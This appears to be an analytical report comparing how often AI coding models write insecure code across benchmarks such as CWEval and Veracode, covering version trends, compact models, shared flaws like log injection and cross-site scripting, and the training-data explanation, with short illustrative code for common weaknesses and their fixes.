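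But OpenAI's models don't consistently write safer code than other vendors' models. GPT-4o Mini had the lowest score in Flood's study, and Claude Fable 5 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol in the test by Wu and colleagues. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared two proprietary model families with five open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and found that neither group was consistently more secure.

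### The search for a counterexample

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overall rate of any model in the tests above, 13% on CWEval, but that is still far from the near-zero rate that would refute the claim about every model. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the same model wrote working but vulnerable code for 290 of 450 tasks, or 64%. Even the smallest tasks in that test average 155 lines and belong to a larger project, while CWEval tasks are functions of about ten lines. A model that reached 2% or 3% on CWEval would therefore need to repeat the result on harder tasks before it counted as an exception.

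A small study of coding agents comes closest to a counterexample. Ong and Vikati (2026), writing for the research site Amplifying, had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex work on two web applications, using prompts that left the security choices open. They then tried attacks such as SQL injection, file names that point outside the permitted folder, and an ordinary user opening a page meant for administrators. The agents passed 92% to 96% of the security tests on the application built with FastAPI, a Python framework, but only 73% to 75% on the one built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework.

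The impressive FastAPI percentages count individual checks passed, not secure programs, and an application that withstands 19 out of 20 attacks is still vulnerable to the other one. The agents did much worse on protections that nobody had requested, where Claude scored 41.7% and Codex 39.6%. None of the 12 sessions added rate limiting, which stops an attacker from quickly guessing thousands of passwords. The same agents also scored lower with Next.js, which suggests that the framework contributed a good deal to the high FastAPI score.

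The newest models with published results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also write insecure code. The security company Endor Labs runs a public ranking based on SusVibes, which it describes as 200 tasks from 108 real Python projects. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 ranked first in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra just behind. Fable 5.1's code worked in 87.2% of tasks and was both working and secure in 37.4%, so more than half of its working code was vulnerable.

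Endor Labs explains that it doesn't tell the agents that the missing code matters for security, but does instruct them to follow security best practices. This makes the results less useful for estimating how models behave by default. But the instruction should have helped the models if it had any effect, so the failure to find a counterexample is stronger evidence than it would be with neutral prompts.

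### What "all" covers

The models in these comparisons come from more than a dozen developers in the United States, China and Europe. They range from DeepSeek Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. They include general and code-specialised models, both open and proprietary. From the results so far, it is fair to say that all widely used, publicly available models write insecure code on security-relevant tasks.

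None of these tests includes the latest releases (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). Every tested predecessor wrote vulnerable code at a substantial rate, so it would be surprising if all three had stopped, but one of them might have improved a great deal.

The case is weaker for systems that outsiders can't use. Flood left out research-only models and anything without public access, and the other testers also used models available to the public or to paying customers. Nobody in these studies tested the models that laboratories keep to themselves or the tools that companies build for their own programmers. Many of those in-house tools presumably run on one of the tested models, but they may not share its vulnerability rate, since the Codex app gave about half as many vulnerable answers as GPT-5.4 did on its own.

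Flood tested ten models small enough for an organisation to host itself, and between 33% and 38% of their answers were vulnerable. All ten were ordinary coding or general-purpose models, so the result may not hold for small models built for one language or one company's code, or for those trained specifically to write secure code.

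## Do newer versions write safer code by default?

Newer versions mostly write safer code by default, though all still write some vulnerable code. Two research teams ran successive versions of the same model families on CWEval, the benchmark that tests both whether each program works and whether it withstands attack. In eight of the nine families they covered between them, the newest version had a significantly narrower functionality-security gap than the oldest on at least one measure, but no family closed the gap. Veracode (2026), which repeats its own test every few months, announced its first meaningful gain since 2025 only in October 2026.

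### Four versions of GPT, Claude and Llama

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Each of the 12 models answered CWEval's 119 tasks ten times, for a total of 14,280 programs. The researchers measured the gap at ten attempts.

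In the last version of each family, the gap was 10.0 percentage points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama. Since the first version, it had narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. Llama's gap had narrowed by 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. These changes imply that the three families started much closer together, with gaps of roughly 32, 31 and 27 points respectively.

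These figures don't fit the paper's title well. Cannavale and colleagues call the narrowing of about 5 points for GPT and Claude "practically marginal", but that figure covers only the first step in each family, such as from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Over all four versions, GPT's gap shrank by about two-thirds. "Not safer" fairly describes only Llama, and even there the last comparison is shaky. The first three Llama versions had 70 billion parameters each, but for Llama 4 the researchers used Scout, one of its smaller models, partly because they lacked the computing power for the largest. They could therefore have missed an improvement in the full-size model.

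Many newer models reason in text before they answer, which could catch some mistakes even if the models learned nothing new about security. The researchers switched this reasoning off in GPT-5.2, and it still had the narrowest gap of the 12 models, so reasoning can't explain all of GPT's progress.

### Seven families over three versions

Santos de Moura and colleagues covered more model families than the earlier study and collected more answers. They tested two proprietary families, from Google and OpenAI, and five open-weight ones, from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They left out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had already covered them. In each family they tested three successive flagships, along with the smaller, cheaper "compact" model where the developer offered one. They collected 100 answers per task and measured the gap at one attempt and at 50. For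 the four oldest proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they reused results from *CWEval* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, because Google no longer offers the two Gemini models.

The newest flagships still had gaps of 13 to 28 points when given one attempt. The table below shows how many points each family's gap has changed since its first flagship. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and brackets mark changes too small to distinguish from chance.

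| Family | Oldest and newest flagship | Months apart | Middle version, 1 attempt | Newest, 1 attempt | Newest, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −20.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | (−1.1) | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | (+1.0) | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | (+0.5) | −5.0 | (−3.3) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | (−1.4) | −4.6 | −7.7 |
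| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | (+0.5) | −3.7 | (no clear change) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −6.5 | (−2.7) | −10.7 |

When given one attempt, all seven newest flagships had a narrower gap than the oldest, six of them significantly. Some of those six results are only moderately strong, so any one of them could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all seven changed in the same direction.

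A good deal of OpenAI's large lead in the table comes from its early starting point. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, while MiniMax's first entry dates from December 2025. Every family except Google narrowed its gap at one attempt by 5 to 12 points a year, and Google narrowed its gap by about 1. These yearly rates are rough, especially for families with only a few months between versions, but the developers look more alike by this measure than by the raw changes.

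Progress was also uneven. All of OpenAI's gain came with GPT-5 in August 2025, whose gap of about 10 points was slightly narrower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot got worse before they got better. At 50 attempts, the gap widened by 7.4, 4.2 and 3.6 points in their middle versions, meaning there were more tasks on which these models wrote working code but no secure version in 50 tries. There was no significant change at one attempt. Qwen's middle version was Qwen 3 Coder, a model specialised for programming.

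Model size doesn't fully explain the gains either. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 have the same number of parameters, and neither reasons before answering, yet the gap at 50 attempts was 11.4 points smaller for V3.2.

### Why the studies disagree about open models

Cannavale and colleagues found that proprietary families improved but open-weight models didn't. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no such split. All five open families they tested narrowed the gap on at least one measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 28 points at one attempt was close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6.

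The most likely reason is that Llama was the only open family in the first study. Cannavale and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to DeepSeek, which turned out to be one of the two families that improved most consistently. The studies also cover different periods. Four of the five open families in the second study start after Llama 4, so most of the progress it found in open models came too late for the first study to measure.

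Santos de Moura and colleagues did not retest Llama, so the finding that it stagnated still stands. They suggest that Llama may follow a pattern similar to that of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, since its security dropped at version 3.3 and then recovered. The first study also had less power to detect small changes because it used ten answers per task.

The two studies found similar results for GPT, the model family they both tested. With one attempt, GPT's gap narrowed from 36.0 to 14.4 points in the first study and from about 30 to 13 in the second, although the studies began and ended with different versions.

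### How Gemini became safer without narrowing its gap

Google's newest flagship writes far more secure code than its oldest, although its gap at one attempt is almost as wide. The approximate results for 100 attempts, averaged over all tasks, show how both can be true.

| Outcome | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Does not work | 31 | 6 |
| Works but is insecure | 31 | 28 |
| Works and is secure | 38 | 66 |

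Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 28 more secure working programs than its predecessor, 25 fewer broken ones, and only 3 fewer that worked but were insecure. These are net changes, so they don't show what happened on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have written secure code for many tasks where its predecessor's code was insecure, while writing working but insecure code for tasks its predecessor couldn't do at all.

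The insecure share of working programs fell from 44% to 30%, so a developer who tests each program and discards the broken ones benefits more than the gap suggests.

The gap between functionality and security narrowed for OpenAI's models because security improved several times as much as functionality. GPT-4o already wrote working code most of the time, so functionality had less room to improve.

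### Flagships and compact models

Developers often choose a compact model to save money or to run it on their own hardware. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 compact models with the flagships of the same stage, both with one attempt and with 50. The gaps did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

The penalty for compact models has shrunk over time. At 50 attempts, the first compact models had wider gaps than their flagships did, by 8.4 points for Google, 5.3 for OpenAI and 9.8 for Qwen. Among the three developers' newest models, only OpenAI's still had a significant penalty, of 4.0 points.

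DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that functional tests are a poor guide to security. With one attempt, it wrote working code almost as often as the much larger V4 Pro, but the gap between its rates of working code and secure code was 5.9 points wider. GLM 4.7 Flash had nearly the same gap as its flagship because it wrote less working code and less secure code by similar amounts.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only compact model that did significantly better than its flagship. Its gap at one attempt was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But the two wrote secure working programs equally often, so Flash must have written more programs that didn't work. Flash is also six months newer. The result is good news for people who want a cheaper model, but it is weak evidence that a small model can be safer than a large one of the same generation.

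OpenAI's newer compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini. The gap at one attempt widened from roughly 12 points in GPT-5 mini to 19 in Luna, and Luna was less secure on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined most closely.

In *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), Veracode found only small differences by model size. Models above 100 billion parameters passed 53% of its security tests on average, and those below 20 billion passed 51%. Each average combines models from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of who built the model.

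### Weaknesses that return

Most individual weaknesses became rarer in newer versions. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose, was less common in the last version than in the first in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. But some weaknesses became more common, including a few that older models had avoided.

The clearest regression is the overload weakness already noted in the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which the CWE catalogue calls uncontrolled resource consumption. In a text-search task, older flagships looked for the user's words exactly as typed, while these treated them as a regular expression, a search pattern written in its own small language. In Python, the change amounts to replacing the first line below with the second:

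```python
return query in text
return re.search(query, text) is not None
```

Both lines find ordinary words. But in a regular expression, `a+` means one or more copies of the letter a, and `^(a+)+$` matches text made up entirely of one or more such groups. Suppose an attacker submits that pattern with a text of 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark. The text doesn't match, but Python's matcher tries different ways of dividing the a's into groups before it reports that. There are 2^29 ways to divide all 30, or about 537 million, and each extra letter doubles the number. One short request can therefore tie up a processor for a long time.

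A regular expression is also more flexible than a plain search, which may be why the newer models used one. Cannavale and colleagues found a similar trend in a closely related weakness, inefficient regular expressions. It appeared in none of the working code from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but in 64% of GPT-4.1's and 75% of GPT-5.2's.

Out-of-bounds reads also returned. In this type of memory error, a program reads past the end of the memory reserved for some data, which can expose secrets stored nearby. In the first study, the rate among working programs rose from 0% for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second study also found that OpenAI's newest models were worse on this weakness than its first ones, which had a rate of zero. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the change to newer models writing more ambitious code, with complicated memory handling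 where older models wrote something simple. That is plausible, but they did not test it. CWEval has so few tasks for some weaknesses that the jump may also reflect a single function.

Integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it, was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Unsafe deserialisation, where loading stored data can run an attacker's code, affected almost every working answer from the newest DeepSeek models. Google's compact models started fully secure against this weakness, then got worse and never fully recovered. Z.ai's and MiniMax's models declined less. The Python prompt contained an unsafe loader, so a model could do worse just by following the given code more closely.

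Nobody has shown why models lose these protections. Santos de Moura and colleagues mention earlier research in which further training on harmless data weakened some of a model's safety behaviours more than others, but they leave open whether something similar happens to secure coding. They advise developers to rerun their security checks after every model change.

### Veracode's series

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the company's 80-task test, which has five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection). In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result for the targeted weakness.

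Veracode's first report, in July 2025, found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55% (Veracode, 2025). The average pass rate was still 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July, when Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) described security as "stalled". Three months later the average was 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest rate, 73%.

The October press release calls 73% a record and says the previous high was 68%, scored by GPT-5.5 in July. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and called it "the highest we've recorded". The record therefore rose by one point, or less than one task out of 80.

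Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, raises two objections to the new average. First, Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from adding stronger models. Second, the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 model scores average 62%, but the pass rates for the four weaknesses average only 50%, and those for the four languages 53%. Between July and October, the pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, and the rates for the other three weaknesses barely changed. If each weakness counts for a quarter of the score, these changes account for roughly one point of the six-point rise.

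Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the categories differently or used a different number of tasks in each. Unequal task numbers are unlikely, since every weakness had 20 tasks according to the spring description. With equal numbers, the average of the four rates must equal the average of the model scores if both cover the same models. The two averages haven't matched in any edition this year.

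| Edition | Average of model scores | Average of the four weakness rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 49% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 50% |

More likely, the headline figure covers only the latest batch, while the breakdowns pool every model Veracode has tested since the series began. The July averages by model size support this. Large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, and no mix of those three groups can average 56%.

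If the breakdowns pool old and new models, they hide most of the recent change. Veracode's totals suggest that it had tested between 100 and 160 models before October. To lift the pooled pass rate for cross-site scripting from 15% to 18%, 18 new models would need to have passed about 35% to 45% of those tasks. The same calculation for all four weaknesses gives the new models an average of 57% to 61%, close to the published 62%. This is only a rough check because the July figures are rounded, but a follow-up test supports it. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* (2026) reports that Sol passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 50%. So Vonk's arithmetic is right, but the six-point rise may still be real.

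The follow-up also shows that a few tasks can produce a large percentage change. Veracode highlights a 15-point gain in Python, from 70% for GPT-5.5 to 85% for Sol, which is a difference of three tasks out of 20. The JavaScript score didn't change, and the overall score rose by only two points, so Sol must have done worse than GPT-5.5 by a task or two in C# and Java.

Vonk's point about the changing set of models still applies to the average, but comparing versions from one developer avoids that problem. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later, a difference of about 19 tasks. OpenAI's scores changed little over the same year, from 70% for GPT-5 to 68% for GPT-5.5, 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for GPT-6-Sol. Most of the year's progress at the top of the ranking came from Anthropic's models catching up with OpenAI's.

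### What "stalled" and "improving" rest on

The claim that security has stalled rests mainly on Veracode's average. Half the tasks behind that average test for cross-site scripting or log injection, and the published pass rate for each has stayed below 20%. A model that passed log injection tasks at the published rate of 12.6% and passed every other task would score about 78%, close to the leaders' 73%. A model could also improve on dozens of weaknesses that Veracode doesn't test without changing its score.

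This helps explain why the two tests can disagree about the same upgrade. On CWEval, which covers 31 weaknesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was about 7 points narrower than Claude Sonnet 4's. On Veracode's test, the newer model scored 50% and the older one 53%, a difference of two or three tasks. Veracode's scanner also doesn't check whether the code does what the comment describes, so its average can't reflect the kind of progress Gemini made by replacing many broken programs with secure ones.

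The claim that models are improving rests mostly on comparing the oldest version in a family with the newest. That comparison supports the conclusion that a developer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol got safer code, but it is a poor guide to the next version because the gains came in jumps and several families got worse in between. OpenAI's record is the best reason not to assume that insecure code will keep declining to zero. After the large improvement with GPT-5 in August 2025, its flagship models made almost no further progress on either test.

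## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models' failures overlap almost completely on some security flaws, such as log injection, but differ widely on others, such as cross-site scripting. Overall failure rates don't show this, because two models with the same rate may fail on different tasks.

### Two models that each fail 40 tasks

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and each writes vulnerable code for 40 of them. If their failures are independent, the second model fails on 40% of the 40 tasks the first one failed, so both fail on 16. If a shared cause fully determines which tasks go wrong, both fail on the same 40. Each model scores 60% in either case.

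| Out of 100 tasks | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 16 | 40 |
| Only one model fails | 48 | 0 |
| Neither model fails | 36 | 60 |
| Vulnerable programs after switching models | 40 | 40 |
| Vulnerable programs left after cross-review | 16 | 40 |

Switching from one model to the other still leaves 40 vulnerable programs. If both models fail on the same tasks, those tasks stay vulnerable after the switch. If their failures are independent, 24 tasks become safe and 24 others become vulnerable, which helps only a developer whose work resembles the first 24.

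Having one model review the other's code could help more. The last row assumes that a reviewer misses exactly the flaws it would have written itself. Under that assumption, it catches 24 of the 40 vulnerable programs if the two models' failures are independent and none if they are shared. The assumption is crude, since a model told to look for flaws may well recognise one it would also have written.

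Real pairs of models usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p1 and p2 are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures:

```
both fail = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

If two models each fail 40% of the time, their joint failure rate is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With a correlation of 0.25, both models fail together 22% of the time. The joint rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two failure rates or lower than their sum minus 1.

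Two models' failures can be positively correlated even if the models didn't learn the same bad habit, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose neither model ever fails on 50 of the 100 tasks, and each fails at random 80% of the time on the other 50. On average, each model fails 40 tasks and both fail the same 32, twice the 16 expected if failures were independent across all 100 tasks.

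### The missing step in logs and headers

The clearest shared mistakes on CWEval are log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). Santos de Moura and colleagues found both near the maximum rate in every model family they tested, in flagship and compact models, both old and new. OpenAI's models were a partial exception on response splitting.

In the log injection task, the insecure Python answers put the incoming message into the log unchanged:

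```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

An attacker can send the word "hello", a line break, and then `[2026-12-05 09:14] Received: backup completed`. The log will show two entries, the second of them forged. The repair is to remove line breaks first:

```python
clean = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {clean}"
```

HTTP response splitting comes from the same omission. A web server's response starts with headers, one per line, followed by a blank line and then the page. If a visitor's text is put in a header with its line breaks intact, the visitor can add headers or write the page that someone else will see. The insecure programs checked the header's type but didn't remove line breaks from its value before assigning it.

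Cannavale and colleagues also found both weaknesses near the maximum in GPT, Claude and Llama, and traced log injection to the same missing step. Together, the two studies cover models from nine developers.

OpenAI's models are a partial exception, which shows that the mistake is avoidable. GPT-5 wrote secure code in more than half of its working answers for response splitting, although OpenAI's newest models lost some of that gain. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models are capable of avoiding the weakness, since the safe program differs from the unsafe one by a single step. They say that, for now, choosing a different model doesn't help with either weakness, and that people should review any generated code that writes logs or headers.

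### Weaknesses that divide the families

The same model families also differ on other weaknesses. The table lists the newest flagships that Santos de Moura and colleagues single out for each weakness. XPath injection is the equivalent of SQL injection for XML documents, which programs search with a query language called XPath. Improper signature verification means a program accepts data without properly checking the cryptographic signature that shows where it came from.

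| Weakness | Solved or much improved | Still weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, MiniMax | Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | OpenAI, DeepSeek | Google, Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| XPath injection (CWE-643) | OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai | Google, DeepSeek |
| Improper signature verification (CWE-347) | OpenAI, Google | Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax |

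The choice of model matters a good deal here. DeepSeek's flagship improved strongly on cross-site scripting and path traversal, but most of its working XPath answers were still insecure. Z.ai's did nearly the opposite. A developer might therefore catch more mistakes by using one model to review the other's code, though not for log injection. Moonshot's flagship almost solved XPath injection but got worse at cross-site scripting, so a model that learns to handle one kind of untrusted input safely doesn't necessarily handle another safely.

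Two models from the same developer can differ on a weakness that models from different developers share. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, is in the better group every time, but OpenAI's compact model isn't. Of the newest models, large and small, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro had path traversal vulnerabilities in fewer than half of their working answers.

Only signature verification separates proprietary from open-weight models. With just two proprietary families and 16 weaknesses examined closely, one split like this could easily be a coincidence, especially since CWEval has few tasks per weakness.

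### Veracode's four weaknesses

In Veracode's test, the contrast between weaknesses is even sharper. The table combines pass rates from Veracode's spring update, its July *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October edition as Vonk reports it.

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
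| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

These are averages over many models, so they don't directly show how often models fail the same tasks. For log injection, though, overlap is unavoidable, because two models that each fail 87.4% of the tasks must have at least 74.8% of the tasks as shared failures, even if their failures are unrelated. For SQL injection, two average models could share all of their failures or none, because each fails only 16.3% of the tasks. A high pass rate therefore doesn't mean that models make different mistakes when they do fail.

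Models differ on cross-site scripting, despite the low average. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of those tasks, more than three times the October average. This fits the CWEval results, where OpenAI's models also did well on cross-site scripting. Both tests suggest that log injection is a nearly universal mistake, unlike cross-site scripting.

### Why some mistakes are shared

Veracode attributes the split to how far a model has to follow the data. A query built by joining strings or an outdated encryption method looks dangerous wherever it appears. To prevent cross-site scripting and log injection, Veracode says, the model has to track a user's text through the program and clean it at the right point. Vonk reports that Chris Wysopal of Veracode told the trade publication TechTarget that the model also has to recognise which data is user input.

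That may well matter in large applications, but it can't explain the failures on CWEval. In the log injection task, a short function takes the message as an argument and writes it to the log. The model has hardly any path to trace, but nearly every model still leaves the line breaks in. Veracode's own tasks also ask for a single function. SQL injection depends on untrusted data as well, yet models avoid it most of the time.

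Vonk suggests that models' mistakes depend on whether a safe function exists. A programmer can prevent most cross-site scripting by using the browser property `textContent`, which displays text literally, instead of `innerHTML`, which treats it as part of the page's code. Log injection has no equivalent safe call. Santos de Moura and colleagues similarly say that models follow the shortest path the language or prompt offers. For example, generated C code rarely escapes text for a web page, because the model would have to write the escaping function itself.

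However, an available safe call isn't enough to make models write safe code. Python and Go can escape such text with one call, yet Qwen's models stayed at the maximum rate for cross-site scripting across all the languages tested. The results fit better with a distinction between safe calls that replace an unsafe one and those that must be added. A parameterised query replaces a joined one, and a modern password hash replaces MD5. The programmer has to write something there anyway, so the safe version takes little extra work. Escaping text, checking a file path and removing line breaks are extra steps, and the program passes ordinary tests without them. Neither test checks this explanation directly, and OpenAI's progress on path traversal suggests that models can learn to add the extra step.

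The missing step may also not always be a flaw. Vonk's own website writes to a log when it fails to store a waitlist sign-up, but an earlier check rejects any address that contains spaces or line breaks, so an attacker couldn't forge an entry even if the address reached the log. A test that covers only the logging function would miss that check. Models might leave line breaks in because much real code cleans its input elsewhere, or because the software that stores the log cleans it. The near-universal failure would then be partly due to a strict rule about which function must clean the input.

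*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. CWEval's log injection tasks don't have that problem, because each has a secure reference solution. But a developer whose logging software already neutralises line breaks can reasonably care less about log injection than about a failure that exposes files.

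The context argument works less well for cross-site scripting. Another part of the program could just as easily escape the text, yet the newest models from several developers mostly write code that escapes it.

### Direct counts of overlap in code

Kahn and Hastings found 17 classes of vulnerability in their nine office scripts. Nine classes appeared in code from all three products, five in code from two, and three in code from only one. They see this as strong evidence that the risk comes from the task rather than the model.

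The three products share nine classes, which is barely more than chance would produce. The reported counts, out of 17 classes, are 13 for ChatGPT, 14 for Copilot and 12 for Gemini. Random selections of those sizes would have about 7.6 classes in common. The published counts also disagree slightly, since the overlaps imply 40 appearances but the three totals add up to 39.

The amount of overlap also depends on how Claude Code grouped its 45 findings into the 17 classes. Broader classes would have produced more overlap and narrower ones less. The study's examples are more persuasive than its totals. All three products wrote email scripts that let spreadsheet data alter the message template, and file-sorting scripts that an attacker could misdirect with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location).

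Larger studies of C code also find that models share weaknesses. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) scanned C and C++ code that several models wrote for 84 files. Every model's code frequently contained unchecked return values, where a program ignores a function's report that something went wrong, and errors in handling blocks of memory. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the nine models in the 2024 study of 331,000 C programs as making "broadly the same coding errors". Both results are good evidence that models make the same types of mistakes in C, but two models can share these weaknesses and still fail on different tasks.

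*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) emphasises the differences between models. It found that each of the six models it profiled had its own distribution of weaknesses. In web applications written by a given model, some features of the visible interface almost always came with a particular vulnerability. The models also repeated flaws across different kinds of application, which the paper takes as evidence that each model has its own coding habits.

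These findings are compatible. A flaw that recurs throughout one model's code may also recur throughout another's, as the log injection results show. Two models can also share their most common flaw but differ in their other flaws, which would give each a recognisable profile.

### Correlated errors outside code

Researchers have measured error overlap more thoroughly on questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

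| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33.3% |

Some of this agreement presumably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has described a connection between the models.

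If the same holds for code, better models could make fewer security mistakes but share more of those that remain. Having one model review another's code would then be less useful than we would expect from the failure rates. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

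Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families solves this. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true or false, and also used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent models would.

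True-or-false claims are very different from code review, but by the formula, such a change in correlation would help little. For the two models that each fail 40 tasks, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce their joint failures from about 25 to 22. Choosing a reviewer that fails only 20 tasks, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 15. Someone choosing a model to review code would therefore do better to consider how often it misses vulnerabilities than whether another company made it.

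## Does training on public code explain it?

Training data is the most common explanation for the mistakes that models share. Experiments partly support this explanation, since a small model wrote safer code after researchers removed flagged code from its training data. It is much less clear how far this explains the behaviour of commercial models, because their developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

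### The argument and who makes it

1. Public code contains many insecure patterns.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what usually follows a given piece of text.
3. Where the usual continuation is insecure, the model therefore writes insecure code.
4. Developers train on overlapping collections of public code.
5. Their models therefore share the fault.

John Smith, a chief technology officer at Veracode, gives the fullest version of this explanation in *Why LLMs are plateauing* (2026). He points out that public code includes deliberately vulnerable projects such as WebGoat, a Java application for teaching security, and says that models treat such examples as legitimate answers to a request. He also argues that security has stagnated because the data has hardly changed. That claim fits poorly with the gains that most model families have made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* states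 the conclusion most directly, calling the flaws shared, "to a first approximation, by every model trained on similar data".

Blain and Noiseux give the same explanation for the missing overflow check in `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, writing that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks such checks and that models appear to have learned to treat the omission as correct. But they infer this from the models' output and don't report counting the checks in public code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) makes a similar inference because every model it tested wrote vulnerable code. Causes other than training data could also explain both results.

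In *GoodVibe*, which presents a method for making code models safer, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also attribute the problem to pretraining on insecure and incomplete code. However, they believe that models can already write secure code but default to common patterns from their training data when a prompt doesn't mention security.

### What imitation predicts

Suppose 70% of public programs handle some task insecurely, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. How often it writes the insecure version depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token. At temperature 1, the software follows the model's probabilities, so 70% of answers are insecure. Lower temperatures favour the likelier option. With p as the insecure share and T as the temperature, the formula is:

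```
insecure answers = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))
```

At a temperature of 0.8, the insecure share of answers is 0.640 / (0.640 + 0.222), or about 74%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely option, so every answer is insecure.

| Insecure share of public code | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 100% |
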